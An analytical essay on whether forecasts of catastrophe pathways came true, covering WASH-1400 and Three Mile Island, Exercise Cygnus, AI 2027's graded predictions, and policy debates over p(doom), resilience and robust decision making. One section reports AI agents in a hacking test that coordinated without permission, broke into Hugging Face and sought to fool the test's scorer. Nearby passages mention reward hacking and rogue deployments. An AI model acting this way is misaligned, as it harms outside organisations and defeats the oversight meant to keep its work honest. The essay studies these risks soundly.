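The failures matter because lucky matches are common. Suppose 200 people each describe a different accident, and each accident independently has a 1% chance of happening within ten years. There is an 87% chance that at least one happens. If one does, the person who described it will look perceptive, even if none of the 200 had any special knowledge.

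Readers also have to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency, once people know an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree experiments with cars, and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this bias in 1975. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Asked later to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. If people misremember their own forecasts this way, they can easily read too much into someone else's.

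### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-documented test of a pathway analysis comes from nuclear power. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how in 1953 General Electric began trying to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster. It made little progress, partly because its staff found it hard to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail. In the 1960s a contractor produced very optimistic figures. Its lowest estimate of the risk implied that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

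In 1972 the government recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger attempt. More than 50 people worked on it for three years. They used fault trees along with event trees, which start from an initial failure and branch according to whether each safety system works. They aimed to find every accident sequence that mattered and calculate its probability.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to Bartel, this was higher than experts had expected, but the study also found that most accidents would do less harm than many people feared.

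The study's ranking of the pathways mattered more than this total. Safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, in which a reactor loses its cooling water almost at once. The study found these were less important than people had thought, and that small leaks, operator errors and disturbances to normal running contributed a good deal to the risk. It also drew attention to blackouts, in which a plant loses both its outside power supply and its backup generators.

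### What the Lewis review found

The study's executive summary made reactor accidents look very unlikely compared with earthquakes, hurricanes and plane crashes. After complaints in Congress that this gave a misleading impression of certainty, the Commission appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that no fault tree or event tree can be mathematically complete. They thought the useful question was whether the analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They called an omission significant if including it would at least double the total risk.

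By that standard, the group could not agree on whether the study was complete. Nobody had found a new sequence of that size in the three years since publication, which some members took as a good sign, but others had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a nuclear plant and be confident that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. The group was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

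The reviewers were much more critical of the error bounds. The study team claimed that its core-melt figure was accurate to within a factor of five, and the reviewers were sure this range was too narrow. The team had very little data on some failures, no good way to estimate failures with a common cause, and detailed models of only two reactors, from which it extrapolated to 100. The reviewers could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, the presenter asked Lewis whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could check, and Lewis said that was exactly right.

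The nuclear industry disputed some of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so it supported Lewis on that point. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, cites another industry report that said the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

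Despite all this, Lewis and his colleagues recommended that the Commission use the method more. They thought analysts could use it to work out how accidents unfold, even without enough data for reliable probabilities. They also complained that the Commission had not acted on the study's most useful finding, because too little of its research and regulation dealt with small leaks, disturbances and human error.

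### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, on 28 March, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, so the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misjudged the situation and shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

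The study was right about the kind of harm and the general mechanism of this accident, but wrong about the exact steps and the plant. It had identified a small leak as a way for core damage to begin and human error as a major contributor, and had predicted that the containment would hold in an accident of this kind. The containment did hold, apart from limited releases. But Bartel notes that the study's analysis of a similar type of reactor included no case in which operators turned off the pumps because they had misread an instrument. The reactor it analysed also came from a different manufacturer and had different steam generators from the one in the accident.

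The accident is harder to reconcile with the study's probability estimate. American plants had been running for roughly 400 reactor-years, so at the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%. It was about 10% at the top of the study's error range, 1 in 4,000, and about 18% at 1 in 2,000. A core melt was therefore about nine times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at the central estimate, so the accident favours the higher rate, which fits the reviewers' complaint about the error bounds. But one event can't establish the true rate, and American commercial plants have not had another core melt in the more than four decades since.

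Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, later said that in 40 years nobody had found an important accident sequence that the study failed to capture. The study did not include the exact sequence at Three Mile Island, so his claim holds only if "sequence" means a broad class of accidents, such as a small leak followed by operator error. It is equally fair to define a sequence by its exact steps and conclude that the study missed the accident.

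The reactor study ranked small leaks as important when most safety work concentrated on large breaks, and the accident supported that ranking. This weakens the objection that a study with so many sequences was bound to get something right, which would be stronger if small leaks had merely appeared somewhere in a long list. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a case study on whether people can foresee the effects of AI, notes that the reactor study made a huge number of small predictions, not a few prominent ones. It adds that many people were already worried about reactors and that the subject was highly specialised, and concludes that the case has little relevance to AI.

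The ranking did not prevent the accident, because the Commission had done little with it. The historian Thomas Wellock writes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* that risk assessment seemed finished after the Commission's withdrawal, until Three Mile Island revived it. The regulators were just as slow to act on blackouts, and made no specific rule about them until 1988. In 2011 a tsunami cut off the emergency power at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The 1975 study covered only failures that begin inside a plant, so it could not have predicted the tsunami. But protecting a plant against a blackout helps no matter what causes the blackout.

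### Rehearsing the wrong pandemic

In October 2016, about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch the virus and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die. Public Health England concluded in its report on the exercise (2017) that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient" to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. It warned in particular that social care might not be able to take the patients hospitals needed to move.

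Covid-19 reached Britain a little over three years later, and by the end of 2023 more than 230,000 people there had died with the disease. Cygnus had given a good idea of the scale and the strain on hospitals and care homes. But the virus was a coronavirus, and officials had practised for a disease that they assumed they could not stop from spreading through the country. They had not rehearsed a lockdown or large-scale testing and contact tracing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

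A smaller exercise, Exercise Alice, had come closer in February 2016. Officials imagined an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and asked for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. So the government had considered the relevant pathway, although most of its planning was for flu. It was reasonable to treat flu as the most likely cause of a pandemic, but a mistake to rely on it so heavily that the plans fitted few other pathways.

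Cygnus led officials to draft emergency legislation, which ministers later used as a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But when Covid arrived, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The other 14 are evidence that identifying a weakness is not enough to get it fixed, though they don't make the exercise a less accurate prediction.

### Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021

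In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI development called "What 2026 Looks Like". In *AI 2027*, a later scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) credit the earlier forecast with several successes, including American controls on AI chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before they answer.

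Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some of Kokotajlo's errors. Its writer, Scott Alexander, was one of his co-authors on the later scenario. Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024 and expected AI to beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also wrongly expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda.

He was right about several developments and some of the mechanisms behind them, but often wrong about the dates. The forecast is less useful as evidence about catastrophes, because its successes concern technology and policy, and its clearest miss, on propaganda, was the closest it came to predicting harm.

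It is also hard to know how much credit Kokotajlo deserves compared with his contemporaries. Readers remember his forecast because so much of it came true, and few go back to the 2021 forecasts that failed. A fair comparison would include what other well-informed people expected at the time. Many more recent predictions would be forgotten in the same way. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It rates as false a prediction, made with 60% confidence, that a particular model series would solve a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

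### How AI 2027 came about

*AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over more and more of AI research until they become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, humans go extinct. Its five authors drew on trend extrapolation, experience at OpenAI, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people, including experts. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

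AI 2027 describes its task as impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It argues that trying is still useful, just as it is useful for the American military to game out a war over Taiwan. Writing the whole story helped the team notice questions and connections they had missed, and concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. In their launch post, Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare.

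In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland argued that specific hypotheses are valuable even if each one is unlikely. He also said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later, so superintelligence arriving later than in the scenario would not by itself show that Kokotajlo's probabilities were wrong.

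### Grading the forecast for 2025

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, it compared the pace of real progress with the pace in its scenario. Overall, real progress was about 65% as fast, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
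| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At 65% of the predicted speed, developments that take 24 months in the story would take about 37. The AI Futures Project calculated that, at that pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

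The 65% depends on how the graders combined the scores. They averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders explained their choice, and it is sensible, but the difference between 65% and 75% is not important. In a later note, the authors described the pace as more like 75%. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put it at about 70–90%.

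One of the forecast's lowest scores, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts highlighted this score in an outside check of the forecast, and a defender of the grading replied in the discussion there that it mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. When the forecast was written, its authors had not seen a randomised trial by METR in which programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, so they overestimated uplift in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Real progress during 2025 could therefore have had little effect on the score.

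The score also assumes that events are following the story's course, only faster or slower. The graders do look for signs that events are taking a different course, but this requires judgement, and they are grading their own work. For example, *AI 2027* had said there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. In 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team called this a potential counterexample but left the question open, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. A strict outside grader might well have counted it as a failed prediction.

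In a survey at the start of 2025, other forecasters' average prediction for the SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. So Kokotajlo's team made much the same error on the benchmark and seems to have done better on revenue. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the author doubts that overshooting is a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much.

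None of these scores is direct evidence about the catastrophe in *AI 2027*. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. *AI 2027* could be right about revenue and coding and still be wrong about what goals AI systems will have. The accurate predictions mainly support its account of how quickly companies will build capable systems, which is a necessary part of the story but not the part most critics dispute.

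### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and each was supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents used the board.

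Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, found that the agents already had a way to cheat on the test and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that it would accept their cheating. This motive is uncertain because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to infer it from what the agents wrote and did. Early reports had assumed a slightly different, simpler motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the goal as stealing the test's solutions instead of doing the tasks.

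People had foreseen some features of the attack much better than others.

| Feature of the attack | Earlier written accounts | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into an outside company | *AI 2027* expected a model with strong hacking skills by late 2025 | Right kind of harm |
| They cheat to get a better score | In *AI 2027*, a model hides evidence that it failed a task | Right mechanism, much smaller scale |
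| They work together without permission | METR had judged small rogue deployments plausible | Partly right |
| They want to fool a test's scorer | In the best-known takeover stories, AI systems want survival, resources or power | Mostly missed |
| The attack begins inside a test | Those stories mostly begin with a model in training or at work | Mostly missed |

The judgement about rogue deployments, in which AI systems run without their developer's permission, dates from only a few months before the attack. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) summarises a METR study of four leading AI companies. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them robust against serious attempts to shut them down. This prediction covered a class of events, with no date or target, and was more useful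 than a story would have been. It only partly matches the attack, because OpenAI had started these agents itself and lost control of what they did together.

The scorer and the test setting were less surprising than the table suggests. Researchers had written for years about reward hacking, in which an AI system pursues a high score instead of doing the intended task. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1-preview, given a malfunctioning hacking test, had got the answer through a weakness in the test's infrastructure. An analyst could have asked what a far more capable model would do in the same position. Hindsight bias is most dangerous here, though, because the result is now easy to recognise as a warning, but almost nobody singled it out at the time from the many odd results of 2024.

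Missing the motive can lead a company to watch for the wrong behaviour. If it expects AI systems to seek survival or power, it might watch for systems trying to copy themselves or resist shutdown. An agent whose only goal is to do well on a test might trigger none of those alarms and still attack another company. A threat model that described an agent's access and abilities without assuming a goal would have covered the July attack. The developers could then have treated the test as a place where an attack might start.

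OpenAI was slow to recognise the attack, even though it had been foreseen in general terms. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. As with the small leaks at Three Mile Island, someone had described the general danger, but the people in charge were not ready for it.

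The July attack tested only the early steps of the catastrophe pathways. It showed that agents can cooperate against their instructions and break into real systems. It gave little evidence about whether such agents could withstand a determined effort to stop them, or would ever want to harm people. It also makes at least one sceptical forecast harder to judge. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that nothing "particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the attack qualifies.

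### Catastrophes that did not happen

Forecasts of technological catastrophe have often failed. Before 2000, many people feared that computers storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900 and break down. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70%. Computers caused only scattered problems, and the recession did not come. Someone who had put the chance at 10% would have given 90% to what happened, compared with Yardeni's 30%, so the standard above favours them by a factor of three.

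It is hard to tell whether the Y2K warnings were wrong. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will later look like a false alarm. But countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious problems, which suggests that many of the forecasts were exaggerated. We could judge the forecasts more easily if forecasters had given separate probabilities of disaster with and without the repairs.

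Opponents of nuclear power made a clearer mistake. Budnitz recalled that they had told themselves that every accident with core damage would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. When part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the public received no significant dose of radiation. The opponents had treated a worst case as the normal result of a melted core. The Reactor Safety Study did better because it analysed separately whether the containment would hold. Contamination on that scale was still possible elsewhere, and in 1986 the reactor at Chernobyl, which had no comparable containment, contaminated large parts of Ukraine and Belarus.

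A detailed pathway can correct a fear as well as create one, but nobody knows how often it does either. Nobody keeps a full list of the accidents that analysts have described, so we can't calculate what share of them came true. Famous successes are over-represented because people look for old predictions after an accident but seldom after an uneventful year. We therefore can't estimate the general accuracy of pathway analysis from the few well-known cases discussed here.

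In the nuclear, pandemic and AI cases, analysts were much better at identifying the kind of harm and some of the weak points than at predicting the setting, the exact steps or the probability. The Reactor Safety Study probably did best on mechanisms because a reactor design can be analysed part by part and there were records of how often valves and pumps fail. Analysts of AI agents have far fewer records, though each incident adds some.

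The cases provide much less evidence about an AI system that is far more capable than people and chooses its own route. Neither a leaking valve nor the Covid virus could search for what engineers or Britain's flu planners had missed. The agents in July did search for weaknesses, and they differed from the earlier stories mainly in their goals and starting points. That is weak evidence that surprises become more common once a system can search, and it comes from one incident, with agents that people eventually stopped.

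## Can policy do without pathways?

Analysts have usually been wrong about the setting and exact steps of a disaster, so a government might prefer policies that don't depend on knowing either. Some critics also want governments to ignore estimates of how likely the disaster is.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made that case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in July 2024. They republished the essay in October 2026, after Coxon's resignation had put p(doom) in the news. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for extinction by AI.

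Forecasters can reason from a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

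Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from data on thousands of small ones. They use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone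 might engage in, not quantitative models.

They argue that a good track record doesn't help here, though it can justify other forecasts that the forecaster can't explain. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One reports the true probabilities, while the other never reports less than 1% and so exaggerates every very rare danger. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

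This overstates the difficulty, because an assessor could look only at the second forecaster's 1% forecasts. If those were right, about 20 of every 2,000 such events would happen, but only about ten actually would. However, nobody has made thousands of checkable forecasts about dangers comparable to AI extinction, so the conclusion still holds for those dangers.

The argument is strongest against policies that take something away from people. If a government forbids companies to release open models, whose weights anyone can download, it owes an explanation to the people who lose out. A probability estimate that the forecaster cannot explain does not provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

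Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that stating these probabilities communicates much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor are not claiming

In a new preface for the 2026 version, AI as Normal Technology says it is not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead anyone or trying to stop safety advocates from talking in probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers are generally good for forecasts, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts. But they want policymakers to know that no validated method produced the probabilities that safety advocates cite. Narayanan also told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential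 threats are among the "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people research them.

Someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument and still study how an AI agent might reach a power grid's controls, because that work doesn't require a p(doom) estimate. Their idea of a speculative risk even supports such research. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines it as a risk that may turn out to be zero, and says further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. If they are right, researchers should investigate the steps it would require. One step is that somebody trusts an AI system with important decisions even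 though it takes commands too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor think earlier tests would prevent this.

AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, the follow-up essay promised in the preface, agrees with the AI safety movement that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes. It argues that "well-grounded rather than speculative causal pathways", such as pandemics, cyberattacks and the slow decay of institutions, are enough to support this conclusion. The essay rejects extinction probabilities as a guide to policy, but it still relies on pathways.

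The line between well-grounded and speculative pathways is not obvious. Nobody has ever taken down the whole internet for a long period, but Narayanan warned his students five years ago that cascading failures could do it. He and Kapoor think that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have a point when he says that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet, and they complain that security specialists have hardly studied the possibility. A pathway can therefore be well-grounded by their standards even if the harm it leads to has never happened.

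### Véliz on cluelessness and Xing on evidence

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so tell us little about the world. According to The Irish Times, nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Another study, with 89 superforecasters as well as other experts, reported a 2.1% chance of one that kills at least a tenth of the population and a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century.

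These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because the groups were answering questions about different outcomes, with deadlines a century apart. But in the 2022 tournament, people's answers to the same question differed by a factor of 100 or more, so many of them must be badly wrong. Some could still be well informed, and Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Two people can also agree about a particular mechanism while disagreeing about the total risk, and a single number doesn't show that agreement. Lohn proposed separate measures of the evidence on each side for much the same reason.

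Véliz also thinks that so much attention to these forecasts increases the risk, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety. That is plausible, but she doesn't measure the effect, and a vivid scenario would probably frighten people at least as much as a percentage.

Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor who dismissed appeals to superintelligence as handwaving, told CNN that people have to establish a "chain of physical evidence, measurable consequences and measurable evidence" before passing laws. Such a chain is a pathway with evidence for each link, so his standard would require pathway analysis before legislation.

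Legislators could meet this standard for a rule that makes laboratories check who is ordering dangerous material. It is much harder to meet for a harm that has never occurred, because nobody can have physical evidence of the last link in the pathway. In those cases, legislators could reasonably ask for evidence about the early links and a good argument about the later ones. They could also require less support for an incident-reporting rule than for a product ban.

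### The replies

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the 2024 essay by arguing that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers just make them less clearly. Her complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible" is a little unfair, because they only said that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible. But they did say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she fairly asks by how much.

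She also denies that forecasters need a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Two days before it reached 70%, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This supports the case for forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters get frequent feedback. They deny that the skill carries over to predicting extinction.

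Hickman's other example is more useful for AI policy. A sceptic puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both say they would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and says it would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and says it would raise theirs only to 10.2%. A policymaker can learn from this which event to watch for and which of the two people it would surprise.

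The numbers also reveal a mistake in the example that nobody could have found if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". If there is a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the sceptic's estimate to one in a thousand, the estimate today must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the figure the sceptic gave.

The event that makes this exchange informative could be a step towards a catastrophe. Hickman says that much of the value of these exercises for policymakers comes from identifying such precursors and the scenarios to avoid, and that the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that.

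A reader of the original AI as Normal Technology essay raised a more serious objection. The essay concludes that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be so confident if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

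They argue partly that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle of government, but it doesn't establish whether a restriction raises or lowers the risk. To show that a restriction can raise it, they argue that if only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw will expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is a legitimate argument, but it describes one pathway, and a government would have to compare it with others, such as a terrorist group downloading a model that a restriction would have kept private.

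Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know what its intervention would change, which it cannot learn from p(doom). Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid would strike if nobody tried to stop it. AI has no similar baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. A pathway at least identifies the step that a policy would act on. In the earlier funding example, too, the funder chose between programmes by the risk each would remove, and a more accurate estimate of the total risk would not have helped.

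### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which the scholars Marchant and Stevens define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay, they sort the possible measures into four groups:

- strengthening society in general, including the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example with more technical expertise in government, research on AI risks and transparency rules for developers
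- direct measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition and open models

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies.

Some of these measures need very little knowledge of pathways. Early warning systems and incident reporting are useful whether the harm comes from an accident, a criminal or an AI system acting on its own. The same is true of pandemic preparation. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only one or two dollars per person a year. The panel didn't have to predict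 Covid, or say whether the next pathogen would come from an animal or from a terrorist using AI.

AI as Normal Technology notes that at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, and that governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation before it. If so, better pathway analysis would not solve the main problem, which is government inaction. But even general preparation involves assumptions about the threat. When Covid arrived, for example, Britain's plans were for flu.

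The more specific measures depend much more on pathways. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who has learned from an AI system how to make a biological weapon must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills. They propose screening orders for synthetic biology, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps. Their proposal attaches safeguards to the steps of a threat model. The model does not specify the attacker or the AI system, and the safeguards would also work against an attacker who did not use AI.

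For cyberattacks they recommend AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended organisations. They are optimistic partly because automated tools have for years found security flaws faster than people can, and defenders, who have better access to their own systems, have benefited most. But they concede that AI could upset this balance for a time, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They add that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI. Governments need that information to judge whether defenders will stay ahead.

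Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend the fourth group of measures, which includes open models, and want governments to be ready to change course. The technologist Ramez Naam is more enthusiastic. In an interview reproduced in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he argues that wide access to AI gives defenders the best tools for protecting their own sites. Asked what would change his mind, he says he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

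To find out whether that is true, someone has to examine how a single model running on a computer could cause mass death, and what would stand in its way, including other people's AI systems. So even a strong supporter of resilience needs an analysis of pathways to decide whether to spread AI or restrict it. The capacity to recover does not help against extinction, because nobody would be left to use it.

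### Robust decision making

Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions prove wrong. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND had developed a formal method for this, called robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is for problems where experts cannot agree on probabilities. The analyst does the following:

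1. List the possible policies, the main uncertainties and the results that matter, and build a model that connects them.
2. Work out how each policy would do in many scenarios, often thousands, without ranking the scenarios by likelihood.
3. Calculate each policy's regret in every scenario, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario.
4. Take a policy that does well in most scenarios and find the conditions in which it does badly.
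5. Design a policy that copes better with those conditions, and repeat the process.

An invented example with three scenarios shows how this works. Each cell gives the total loss, including the cost of the policy, followed by the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Attackers gain more from AI than defenders | Defenders gain more than attackers | An AI system escapes human control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
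| Restrict access to powerful models | 4 (0) | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | 4 |
| Release models widely | 9 (5) | 2 (0) | 12 (7) | 7 |
| Build resilience | 5 (1) | 3 (1) | 11 (6) | 6 |
| Build resilience and prepare an emergency shutdown | 5 (1) | 4 (2) | 7 (2) | 2 |

Suppose the analyst starts with the first three policies. Building resilience is nearly the best choice in two scenarios, but it does badly if an AI system escapes. The analyst therefore adds a plan for shutting down data centres in an emergency. This makes the result one point worse if defenders have the advantage, but four points better in the escape scenario. The new policy is never more than two points worse than the best one, although it is not the best in any scenario.

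Of the three approaches, this one requires the most pathway knowledge. To enter 11 for resilience in the escape scenario, the analyst has to judge what an escaped system could do to a well-prepared country. To enter 7 for the last policy, they have to judge whether people would notice in time and whether the shutdown would work. They need to know roughly how the escape would proceed, but not where or when it would happen.

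The result also depends on which scenarios the analyst tests. If the analyst leaves out the escape column, building resilience looks like the best policy because its largest regret is only one point, but when the column is included, the policy with the emergency shutdown is best. A computer can generate thousands of scenarios by varying the quantities in a model, but it can't vary something nobody put in it. If Soares is right that a superintelligence would use methods beyond human imagination, the most important column may be missing, or the analyst may have no idea what numbers to put in it.

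The method also doesn't remove the need to think about likelihood. The emergency plan is worth having, on average, if an escape is more than a quarter as likely as defenders having the advantage. A sceptic who puts the escape at 1% and the defenders' advantage at 60% would therefore leave the plan out, while someone who puts them at 20% and 60% would include it. Neither needs a precise p(doom), only a view on whether the escape is likely enough to pass that threshold. This is a much easier question, although the people in the September exchange would probably still disagree about it.

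### Halting development

Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence because of the convergence claim, that nearly every route from such a system ends in the same disaster. If the claim is true, people can prevent the disaster by never building the system, even if they know very little about what it would do. A halt depends less on predicting how AI would kill people than any other policy discussed here does.

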